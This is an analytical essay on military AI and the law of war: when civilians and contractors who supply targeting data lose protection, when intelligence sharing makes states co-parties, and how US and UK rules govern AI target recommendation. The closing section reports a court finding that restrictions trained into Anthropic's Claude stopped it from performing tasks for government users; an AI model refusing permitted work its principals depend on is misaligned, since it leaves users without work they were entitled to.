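The same reasoning applies to intelligence work. At one of the ICRC's meetings, the experts discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building where soldiers had taken cover, to show the attacking force where they were. They thought whether she was participating directly depended on how much her information mattered to carrying out that attack. The ICRC accordingly counts identifying and marking targets as direct participation, as well as analysing tactical intelligence and sending it to attacking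 forces. A person who only collects broader intelligence for an armed group, such as reports on the enemy's politics or finances, remains a civilian supporter.

On 22 October 2022, several people in southern Ukraine saw a low-flying Russian cruise missile and pointed their phones at it. An app called ePPO sent the missile's position and course to air-defence stations within seconds, and the military shot it down. Hathaway, Pe'er and Vera (2025) describe the case in *Crowdsourced War*. They list providing real-time information for an immediate attack among the few kinds of help that lawyers agree count as direct participation in hostilities, and they doubt that the app's users know this.

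Other cases are less clear. Molfar, a private Ukrainian company, used a Russian soldier's social media post to locate his unit forty miles behind the lines and gave the location to Ukrainian intelligence. Ukraine attacked the site two days later. Another of Molfar's reports was followed by a strike a month later. Under the ICRC's approach, the delay does not determine whether the analysts took a direct part in hostilities. They did if they were helping to prepare a specific attack, and probably did not if they were adding to a general picture of Russian positions. But a company that hands over coordinates may not know which it is doing.

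These civilians had no authority over any weapon. Their reports through the app were only advice, because an air-defence officer could have ignored every one. But the civilians may still have taken a direct part in hostilities. Officials who say that an adviser or a program only recommends, and that a soldier decides, are describing who is accountable for the decision, not whether the adviser has joined the fighting.

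### What the military critics object to

The ICRC had hoped for a consensus document but did not get one. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor who wrote one of the project's foundational papers, recalled in a 2010 critique that a significant number of the experts, including him, asked the ICRC to delete their names because they feared readers would think they supported the text. The ICRC eventually published the guidance without naming any participants. Schmitt praises much of it, but his general complaint is that the laws of war balance military necessity against humanity and the ICRC repeatedly tipped the balance towards humanity. He expected states to be sceptical of the guidance.

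On causation, Schmitt would ask how critical an act is to the direct application of violence against the enemy. After Israel attacked Iranian nuclear scientists in 2025, he argued that the military significance of such work could make the scientists direct participants. The ICRC would consider them protected from attack unless they were working on a specific operation, although some experts at its meetings had wondered whether that answer could hold for the nuclear weapons scientists of the Second World War. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* is closer to Schmitt's view, extending direct participation to acts that contribute effectively and substantially to an adversary's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations.

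Nils Melzer, the ICRC lawyer who edited the guidance, replied that a test of importance invites self-serving use and leads to error and abuse. That seems right as far as it goes, since any army can persuade itself that the enemy's best engineers are critical. Hathaway and colleagues add a reason that should matter to the critics. American lawyers developed the broad reading after the September 11 attacks with the makers of roadside bombs in mind, but the same reading now exposes Ukrainian app users, and Americans who donate to online weapons appeals, to attack. Yet the one-step rule also produces odd results in borderline cases, because it can protect a bomb-maker who may be more dangerous than anyone who plants his bombs.

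Courts have differed on which kinds of support count as direct participation in a war. In the case of Pavle Strugar, who commanded the Yugoslav forces that shelled Dubrovnik, the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal counted sending military information for a belligerent's immediate use, but not giving specialist advice on the correct maintenance of weapons. Israel's Supreme Court, ruling on targeted killings, went further and counted people who service unlawful combatants' weapons as direct participants, however far they are from the battlefield.

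### A contractor who tunes a targeting model

Suppose a civilian engineer works for a company whose software finds rocket launchers in drone video. In peacetime she trains the model on old footage at the company's offices. This is research and design, which the ICRC does not count as direct participation in hostilities, however useful the model later becomes.

War breaks out, and the company sends her to a headquarters near the front. One evening an officer tells her that a battery will attack launchers in an orchard at 2 a.m., but the model keeps missing them under the trees. She lowers its detection threshold, runs the day's footage again, removes the false alarms and sends six grid references to the battery. Lawyers on both sides of the dispute would call this direct participation, because she has identified targets and passed tactical intelligence to attacking forces.

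Most of her work is harder to classify. If she restarts a crashed server, she would tend to keep her civilian protection under the Yugoslav tribunal's reasoning but might lose it under the Israeli court's. If she retrains the model each week for use along the whole front, the ICRC's examples support either answer. The ICRC counts loading bombs before anyone has chosen a target as taking a direct part, but not preparing a general campaign of unspecified operations.

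Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon, a doctoral researcher at Newcastle University, addresses nearly the same problem in Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026). She wrote it after Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared eighteen American technology companies "legitimate targets" in March 2026. One of them, Palantir, supplies the US military's Maven targeting software. Keskin Kalyon concludes that the great majority of Palantir's employees remain protected, including those who build its general AI infrastructure. But she thinks an engineer who helps to operate Maven in the campaign against Iran may be taking a direct part, even without knowing which strikes will follow. She relies on Melzer's point that a trainer who prepares someone for a particular hostile act can take a direct part without knowing exactly when or where it will happen.

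The argument works for the orchard but is less convincing for the weekly retraining. If a whole campaign counts as one operation, nearly every wartime software update becomes part of it, and the ICRC's exception for building capacity covers very little.

While the engineer takes a direct part in hostilities, the enemy may attack her, and its commanders need not count her death as civilian harm when they judge proportionality. On the ICRC's reading, she regains protection as soon as she finishes, which critics deride as a "revolving door". A permanent post in the strike cell could expose her to attack at any time, because the ICRC considers that a contractor whom an army gives a continuous combat function has in effect joined its armed forces. If she has not joined them, she has no combatant's immunity, and the other side could prosecute her for taking part.

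An attacker who is in doubt must presume that the engineer is a protected civilian. But nobody can see from outside which file she edited, and the headquarters she works in is a lawful target in any case. Whether a causal test makes sense for the model itself, rather than the engineer, is a separate question.

### Responsibility for another force

The leading cases on state support for other people's wars concern rebels. In the 1980s the United States financed, armed and trained the contras, who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses of civilians. In its 1986 judgment the court found that the contras had planned a number of operations in close collaboration with American advisers and with the help of American intelligence, but it refused to attribute the contras' acts to the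 United States. It held that even a decisive American role in selecting targets and planning operations would not be enough. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

The court still held that arming and training the contras was an unlawful threat or use of force, and that supplying them with money, weapons and intelligence was unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs.

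In 1999 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslav tribunal adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial for crimes in north-western Bosnia. The rules that applied to him depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of the government in Belgrade, so the judges asked whether Belgrade had overall control of it. A state has overall control when it equips and finances a force and also coordinates its military activity or helps to plan it in general terms, even if it orders no particular attack. In 2007, in a case accusing Serbia of genocide, the International Court of Justice kept the stricter test for deciding whether a state is responsible for a group's acts. It accepted that the overall control test might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, and the test is now mostly used for that.

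Both tests fit an alliance between governments poorly, because an allied army already answers to its own state. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by a United Nations body of legal experts, has two rules for this situation. One of them, Article 17, makes a state responsible if it directs and controls another state in committing a wrongful act. The Commission meant actual direction of the operation and excluded mere influence or suggestion.

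Article 16 covers knowing aid or assistance and is easier to satisfy. According to the summary of the Commission's commentary in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, the helping state must know the circumstances of the wrongful act and intend its help to facilitate that act, and the act must actually occur. The act must also be one that would have been wrongful if the helping state had done it. A significant contribution is enough, even if it is not essential. Moynihan (2016) mentions states that opened their airspace or territory for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and others that allegedly assisted American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan.

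The requirement of intention is contentious because it comes from the commentary, while the article refers only to knowledge. The difference matters greatly for intelligence sharing, because a government may give an ally the address of an enemy commander knowing that the ally often destroys the whole apartment block, but wishing that it would not.

### When a supporting state becomes a party

A state can be at war without having acted unlawfully, for example if it joins the defence of an invaded country. *The International Law of Intelligence Sharing During Military Operations* (Milanovic, 2023) therefore separates three questions: whether sharing intelligence makes a state a party to the conflict, whether it breaks a rule that forbids the sharing itself, and whether it makes the state complicit in someone else's wrong.

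No treaty lists the kinds of help that make a state a party to a war. Once a state is a party, the laws of war apply to its own operations, and its enemy may lawfully target its soldiers and military equipment. In *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law*, Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne (2024) look, broadly, for a contribution directly connected to the hostilities and for coordination with the side that receives it. Most lawyers agree that sending weapons is not enough. Julia Grignon reached that view about Ukraine's supporters in *Co-belligerency*, a paper for IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute. Lawyers agree much less about whether sharing intelligence is enough.

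### Wiesbaden

In March 2025 the *New York Times* published an investigation by Adam Entous into how the United States had helped Ukraine choose what to hit. The newspaper's summary, also published by the Deccan Herald as *Key takeaways from United States secret military partnership with Ukraine*, describes Task Force Dragon, an operation at the US Army garrison in Wiesbaden, Germany. Each morning American and Ukrainian officers set priorities among Russian units, equipment and infrastructure. American and allied intelligence officers then searched satellite images, radio emissions and intercepted messages to locate these, and the task force gave the Ukrainians coordinates to shoot at. Officers called the locations "points of interest" because they worried that the word "targets" would provoke Russia. One American official told Entous that the phrase also let an officer deny, without lying,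 having passed the Ukrainians a target.

According to Entous, the Americans more tightly controlled the use of HIMARS, the precise rocket launchers that Ukraine received in 2022. Ukrainian crews were supposed to fire only at coordinates from Wiesbaden, and they needed an electronic key card that the Americans could switch off. In January 2024, officers from both countries together planned a campaign of missile and drone attacks on about 100 military targets in Crimea.

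Part of this was already public in February 2023, when Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* that they relied on coordinates supplied or confirmed by Americans for the great majority of their strikes with advanced American rockets. American officials replied that Ukraine did not ask Washington to approve its targets. By the end of 2025 Entous was describing the partnership as unravelling, the subject of his interview with the think tank CSIS, *Adam Entous on U.S.-Ukraine Relations in 2025* (2026).

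The ICRC's criteria give the clearest result. An analyst who finds a Russian command post in a satellite image and sends its position to a rocket battery is doing something the ICRC lists as direct participation. A civilian analyst who calls the post a "point of interest" is still participating directly, because the criteria concern the information's role in the attack. For American service members, the answer depends first on whether the United States is a party to the war.

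Effective control is much harder to show. The International Court of Justice did not think choosing the contras' targets would have been enough, and Ukraine's army had far more independence than the contras. It had its own commanders and government, and it attacked Russian forces with other weapons without asking anyone. The key card is the best evidence of effective control, but it only let the Americans prevent a strike, not order one. For the same reason, the arrangement falls short of direction and control under Article 17.

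The Yugoslav tribunal devised the overall control test to determine whether an armed group was fighting for an outside state. American support for Ukraine comes close to meeting the test's wording, because the United States equipped and helped to finance Ukraine's forces, and its officers helped to plan their operations. But applying the test here would imply that Ukraine's army was fighting on behalf of the United States, when it was defending its own country.

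Article 16 hardly applies to ordinary strikes. A Russian headquarters is a lawful target, so an American who helps Ukraine hit one is not assisting a wrongful act. That would change if American officers knowingly supplied coordinates for an unlawful attack. Opinio Juris' *Intelligence Sharing and Ukraine* (2022) puts the main burden on the receiving state, which must verify what its allies send before it fires. A rule that crews fire only at American coordinates makes this duty hard to carry out, since the Ukrainians may have had no comparable source to check the coordinates against.

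Lawyers disagree most about when support makes a state a party to a war. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*, a series of posts from the US Military Academy at West Point, Schmitt described a case he considered obvious, in which a state becomes a party by joining in planning another state's combat operation and giving essential help, provided that the operation would have started an armed conflict had the helper carried it out alone. An American missile attack on Crimea would plainly have started one, and Entous reports joint planning. Whether the help was essential remains open. Washington could argue that its coordinates made Ukrainian strikes more accurate and saved scarce rockets, but that Ukraine would have fired without them.

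Wentker and colleagues' approach reaches a similar result more easily, because coordinates for a strike connect directly to the fighting and the two armies coordinated every day. Others object to adding contributions together in this way. The University of Birmingham's *Legal arguments and political cost* accepts that help from many countries builds up Ukraine's capacity to fight, but denies that separate acts can combine to make a state a "co-party" unless they have the required legal character. The objection is sound for weapons and money but weaker for Wiesbaden, where a single set of coordinates could be the last thing a crew needed before it fired.

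If Entous's account is accurate, the case for calling the United States a party is stronger than it looked in 2022, when lawyers were arguing from scattered leaks. But the conduct of the two governments is evidence against it. Washington never described itself as a party. Russian officials often claimed to be fighting NATO, but Russia did not attack the garrison. Lawyers who favour a high threshold can cite this restraint as state practice, but it is weak evidence of what either government thought the law was, because both had good reason to avoid a war between nuclear powers.

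## What current rules require when AI helps choose targets

Most rules on military AI apply to weapons, and lawyers do not usually classify a program that proposes targets to an officer as a weapon. The strictest controls therefore cover machines that can attack without a person's approval. Software used to prepare that approval falls mainly under broader duties, many of them older than AI. By contrast, a civilian analyst's protection from attack depends on how her information is used in an attack, not on her job title.

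### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which governs the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

Under the directive, a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself is autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A drone that searches for and attacks any tank of that model is therefore autonomous.

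A semi-autonomous weapon may, by itself, find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target. It still counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select targets.

The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, which is hard to apply to software that recommends targets. If a program picks one warehouse out of four thousand buildings and an officer approves it, both have arguably identified it for engagement. Under the directive's categories, whoever gives final approval seems to count as making the selection, but the directive sets no minimum for what that person must know or do.

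The directive probably doesn't cover software at a headquarters, because it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It also excludes unarmed platforms, including surveillance drones that find targets.

The exclusion depends on what counts as a weapon system, which the directive defines using the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. The dictionary has long defined a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel they need. A lawyer could argue that a program sending coordinates to a rocket battery is related equipment. The argument is weaker for a general platform that serves aircraft, ships and artillery and also handles intelligence reports, because no particular weapon depends on it.

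The same computer-vision model, trained to recognise crates of rockets, could therefore fall under three different sets of requirements:

| Arrangement | Category | Must the design allow human judgment? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters software ranks the warehouse first, an officer approves it, and a crewed aircraft bombs it | Software probably outside the directive | Not under this directive | No |
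| An armed drone marks three trucks on a screen and its operator chooses one | Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | No |
| An armed drone patrols for two hours and attacks any truck it identifies as carrying rockets | Autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives it |

The model could mistake irrigation pipes for rockets in every row. When it is used at headquarters, the directive doesn't require anyone to test it for that mistake.

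The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020, apply to the department's AI in general, including programs that help choose targets. They call for appropriate judgment and care, methods that staff can understand and audit, testing for each defined use, and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are sensible aims for a program that ranks buildings as targets, but the directive's senior officials do not check whether such a program meets them.

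### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule mainly governs design, but the armed services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise that judgment. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not use the phrase "human in the loop".

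The directive includes a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, but officials sometimes describe it as stricter than that. A Defense Department official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may be how American forces operate, but the directive does not require it.

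Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the directive's 2012 wording on appropriate human judgment without clearing up its ambiguity. The vagueness lets the standard cover different situations. A ship's captain who switches on a gun to shoot down incoming missiles cannot approve every shot, so he has to exercise that judgment when he decides to turn the gun on. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS that his colleagues drafted the current version to adapt to new technology. But a targeting officer with a list of warehouses cannot tell from the same standard whether ninety seconds per building is enough.

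Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them, because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Tighter definitions would help distinguish semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons, but they would have little effect on headquarters software unless the Pentagon also narrowed the exclusion for systems that are not weapons.

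The directive's more specific requirements would suit decision support well. Trained operators must readily understand the interface, including which actions the system will take and which are left to them. They must get clear feedback on the system's status. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technologies and data sources. An officer who had all this for a ranked list of targets would have some of the independent grounds for doubt needed to refuse a recommendation.

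### The senior review

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve it before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

Before development, reviewers check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its users intend. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Reviewers also check how its targeting logic deals with risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they check that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions against an enemy who interferes, that its operators are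 trained, that there is a plan to monitor changes in its data and surroundings, and that the legal review is complete. A weapon whose algorithms, missions or targets later change substantially must go through the process again.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Neither do some non-lethal systems, or some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by engaging equipment rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review for any other weapon if there is an urgent military need.

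The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons makes sense if the operator really chooses the targets. But a developer can avoid two rounds of senior review by adding an approval button, and the directive has no measure of how often operators press it without checking what they are approving. Farm Gate bombers met a similar rule simply by carrying a Vietnamese airman in the back.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

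Joint targeting doctrine applies to headquarters software more directly, because it sets out how staffs choose targets, whatever tools they use. The latest public edition is from 2018. The Pentagon updated the doctrine in September 2024 and approved another revision in April 2026 without announcing it. The newest version is unclassified but unpublished, and Bloomberg News described it in a report that NDTV carried.

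According to a new chapter on the future of targeting, current practice relies on "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions". The chapter predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

Specialists would describe a person who only monitors a system as "on the loop". If the officer responsible for the warehouse has to take an urgent call, a system that needs his approval will wait, but one that he only monitors will go ahead unless he objects. Under the definition of advice used here, a recommendation is no longer advice if the system carries it out when nobody answers.

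The quoted passages leave some doubt about how far the Joint Staff intends to go, because "actions" could mean attacks, moving a drone's camera or drafting a fire order. The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise anyone to use such systems now. Joint doctrine also guides commanders but binds them less tightly than a directive does.

The document warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on automation says that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement whatever tool they use. The document also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but Bloomberg found that it does not supply them.

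They expect AI to confirm information about a target by comparing data from several platforms. This will help only if the same model has not interpreted the data from every platform. Targeting experts who spoke to Bloomberg suggested a more promising use, in which software checks a proposed target against public maps and flags anomalies for a person to examine. An anomaly would give the reviewer a reason, missing from the original recommendation, to reject the target.

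The Pentagon replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both claims concern the present, so they are compatible with the new chapter. The reply does not specify which operational decisions count as critical, or whether adding a building to a list of candidate targets is one of them.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

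President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews of the directive.

The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early October. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without making it public, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

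The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Having a person watch the system and step in when something goes wrong would meet that definition. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment". However, the update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals. That wording implies that people keep the authority to give orders, but it does not specify how many separate orders they must give.

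A less noticed paragraph may matter more for software that only makes recommendations. In it, the President told the Committee on National Security Systems and the director of the White House budget office to issue a policy on AI across national security systems, also within 90 days. Such a policy could set rules for targeting platforms even if no one classifies them as weapons. The President also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and provided for a classified annex, so some of the rules may stay secret.

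The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its "associated guidance". A framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum in October 2024 had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. Few other American rules dealt specifically with decision support. The new policy could restore this restriction, but the June memorandum does not require it to.

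### The Senate's draft for the 2027 defence bill

Congress began writing its own rules in the same week. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the draft's text on AI to a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft.

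The draft would put the Pentagon's standard of appropriate human judgment into law and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then fills in some of what the directive leaves open. The systems it covers must:

- allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an action;
- include fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control;
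- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic they use to select targets;
- operate in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Most of these provisions concern weapons, but according to NOTUS, one would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Planning includes much of the work that staffs do before a commander approves a target, so the clause would apply even to a program that never controls a weapon. The clause has the same weakness as the directive, because the draft does not say what that judgment involves.

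The records could be more useful than the general standard. The American rules on advisers in El Salvador worked only when someone reported what had happened in the field. A log of why a program chose the warehouse would let an investigator reconstruct a mistake without relying on an officer's memory. To show whether the officer's approval was a real check, the log would also have to record what he saw, how long he looked and how often he refused approval. The provisions Liang describes cover the program's part in the decision more clearly than the officer's.

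The repository raises a similar problem, because what officers report will depend on how the Pentagon defines a near miss. If a program nominates a clinic and a lawyer notices and removes it from the list, the safeguard has worked, but the system has still produced a near miss. If officers report only bombs that nearly fell on the wrong place, the repository will omit the errors that people catch early, and those errors would be the clearest evidence of how far to trust the software.

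The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI and largely supports the department's expansion of generative AI. It would also assign the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, to check autonomous systems. A separate section, from Democrat Mark Kelly and Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills that troops need to keep. Those skills also matter when AI gives advice, because an officer who has never built a target file by hand will find it harder to notice errors in one.

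The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but it leaves the details to the Pentagon. When NOTUS reported during the summer, the Senate bill had not reached the floor and the two chambers still had to agree on a common text, so none of these provisions bound the Pentagon at that point. The draft would also ban letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

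### Precautions in attack

Under international humanitarian law, the people who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions whatever equipment they use, including software that recommends targets. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out this duty. The United States has not joined that treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. A commander who approves a strike on a warehouse that a program has ranked as a target must therefore still verify that it is a military objective.

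"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the duty varies with the time and information available. A staff that has a week but accepts a score without watching the video has probably not done enough. If the rockets are about to launch, a brief look at the live video may be all that anyone can do.

AI can make the commander's duty more demanding because it changes what is practicable. Once software can compare a target with the no-strike list in a second, a staff has little excuse for skipping the comparison. Software can also produce more candidates than anyone can verify. A commander who asks for forty targets an hour has caused part of the time pressure, so that pressure is a weak justification for skipping checks.

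Humanitarian law sets no score at which a building becomes a lawful target. If the program gives the warehouse a score of 0.8, the officer needs to know what the number measures. It might mean that four out of five such buildings in a test held weapons, or only that this building resembles known weapons stores more than most do. When there is doubt, the law presumes that a building normally used for civilian purposes is civilian, and the number cannot settle the legal question of whether real doubt remains.

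Dorsey and Bo's concern about human involvement is also about whether the person with the legal duty can still carry it out. Blanchard and Bruun, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treat a user's ability to challenge the system as a safeguard. Where verification is feasible, that ability is also part of obeying the law. Nadibaidze and colleagues' point about humans in the loop has a legal side too, because the law requires verification and a signature alone does not provide it.

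Commanders cannot verify everything themselves, so they rely on analysts, and the law allows this when the reliance is reasonable. Whether they may rely on an AI model in the same way depends on what they know about its record. They can ask an analyst how she reached her view and judge the answer. To judge a model's output, they may need results from tests on similar terrain, which someone must have run before the attack.

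### Legal review of weapons

Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break the law in some or all circumstances. A lawyer examines the weapon before the armed forces adopt it. The United States requires weapons reviews under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 expressly extends them to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including modifications.

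There seems to be a good case for putting software that nominates targets through weapons review. A program that finds, ranks and proposes targets shapes how a force conducts attacks, so it can be considered a "means or method" of warfare. A fault in it can affect every attack that follows from its lists, and the review is meant to discover legal problems before they are repeated in battle. The argument against review, which seems weaker here, is that the software harms nobody directly. Armies do not send binoculars or maps for weapons review, although soldiers use both to find targets. The case for review is less convincing for a program that translates intercepted radio traffic, which an army may use for many purposes other than attack.

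Even a state that agrees to review such software will find it difficult. A lawyer who examines a bomb can usually assume that next year's bomb will behave the same way, but a company may retrain a targeting model every week. The model's lawfulness also depends on matters outside the code, such as how many targets officers must consider in an hour and whether they can see the original video. A useful review would have to cover these working arrangements as well as the program, and start again when either changed substantially. Directive 3000.09 has a rule of this kind in its senior review of autonomous weapons, but no equivalent for headquarters software.

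American policy on drone defence treats weapons and other equipment differently. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up approvals. Lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, and systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. This approach makes sense when a base needs a jammer quickly, but a similar one would be riskier for targeting software, because a sensor that feeds a ranking model can help determine which building a force bombs.

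### British policy

The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it has a treaty duty to review new weapons. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), its Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American wording, this promise applies to weapons and can allow a person to decide well before the attack.

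The ministry dealt with other AI in a later directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). It covers AI across the armed forces, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. Teams must assess a project's ethical risks, and defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. A British program that only ranked warehouses would therefore fall under a dedicated AI directive from the start.

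The British approach avoids having to decide whether software is a weapon system. But it relies heavily on internal officials, who cannot predict from a risk assessment at the start of a project how an officer will treat the program's recommendations when busy. The American directive has stricter testing requirements for the weapons it covers.

### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2023, its members told a group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the result could be a binding protocol or a political statement. The experts report to the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026, where member states must decide what to do next. The states work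 by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Whatever its legal force, the instrument concerns lethal autonomous weapons. The experts' working drafts describe these as systems that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. This description doesn't cover a program that sends an officer a recommendation, as long as the officer has to approve it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he considers "morally repugnant", according to NDTV. Such a ban would not apply to the warehouse list.

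The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, covers software that helps leaders make decisions. States that endorse it agree to train personnel to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The declaration addresses the right problem, but it is not legally binding and has no inspectors or penalties.

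### Limits written into contracts

Companies can also restrict how a military uses their software. The American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

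Liang reports that on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon objected to vendors' limits on practical grounds, because a model that refused a task might fail during an operation. Officials also made a constitutional argument that elected leaders and commanders, rather than suppliers, should decide how American forces fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, later celebrated the outcome in court by writing that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

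Negotiations failed, and in March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The company challenged both designations, and the courts have ruled differently on them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

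On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon had good reason to worry. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he noted that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Katsas reasoned that a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". He rejected the retaliation claim because he concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy.

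Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. Her argument is about the scope of the statute and does not resolve the majority's practical concern. Commanders do need to know in advance what a model will refuse to do, but the Pentagon could meet that need by testing the model and declining to buy it, without designating its maker a security risk.

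The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and defence contract work. Press Rundown reports that the panel delayed when its decision takes effect, and Anthropic is considering asking the full appeals court to review it. The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand for now, although the judges disagree about the government's motives.

The June memorandum would make such disputes rarer. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act in ways inconsistent with the policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how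 the government uses their products. The memorandum denies suppliers a power similar to the one American officers held over Ukraine's rocket launchers through the key card.

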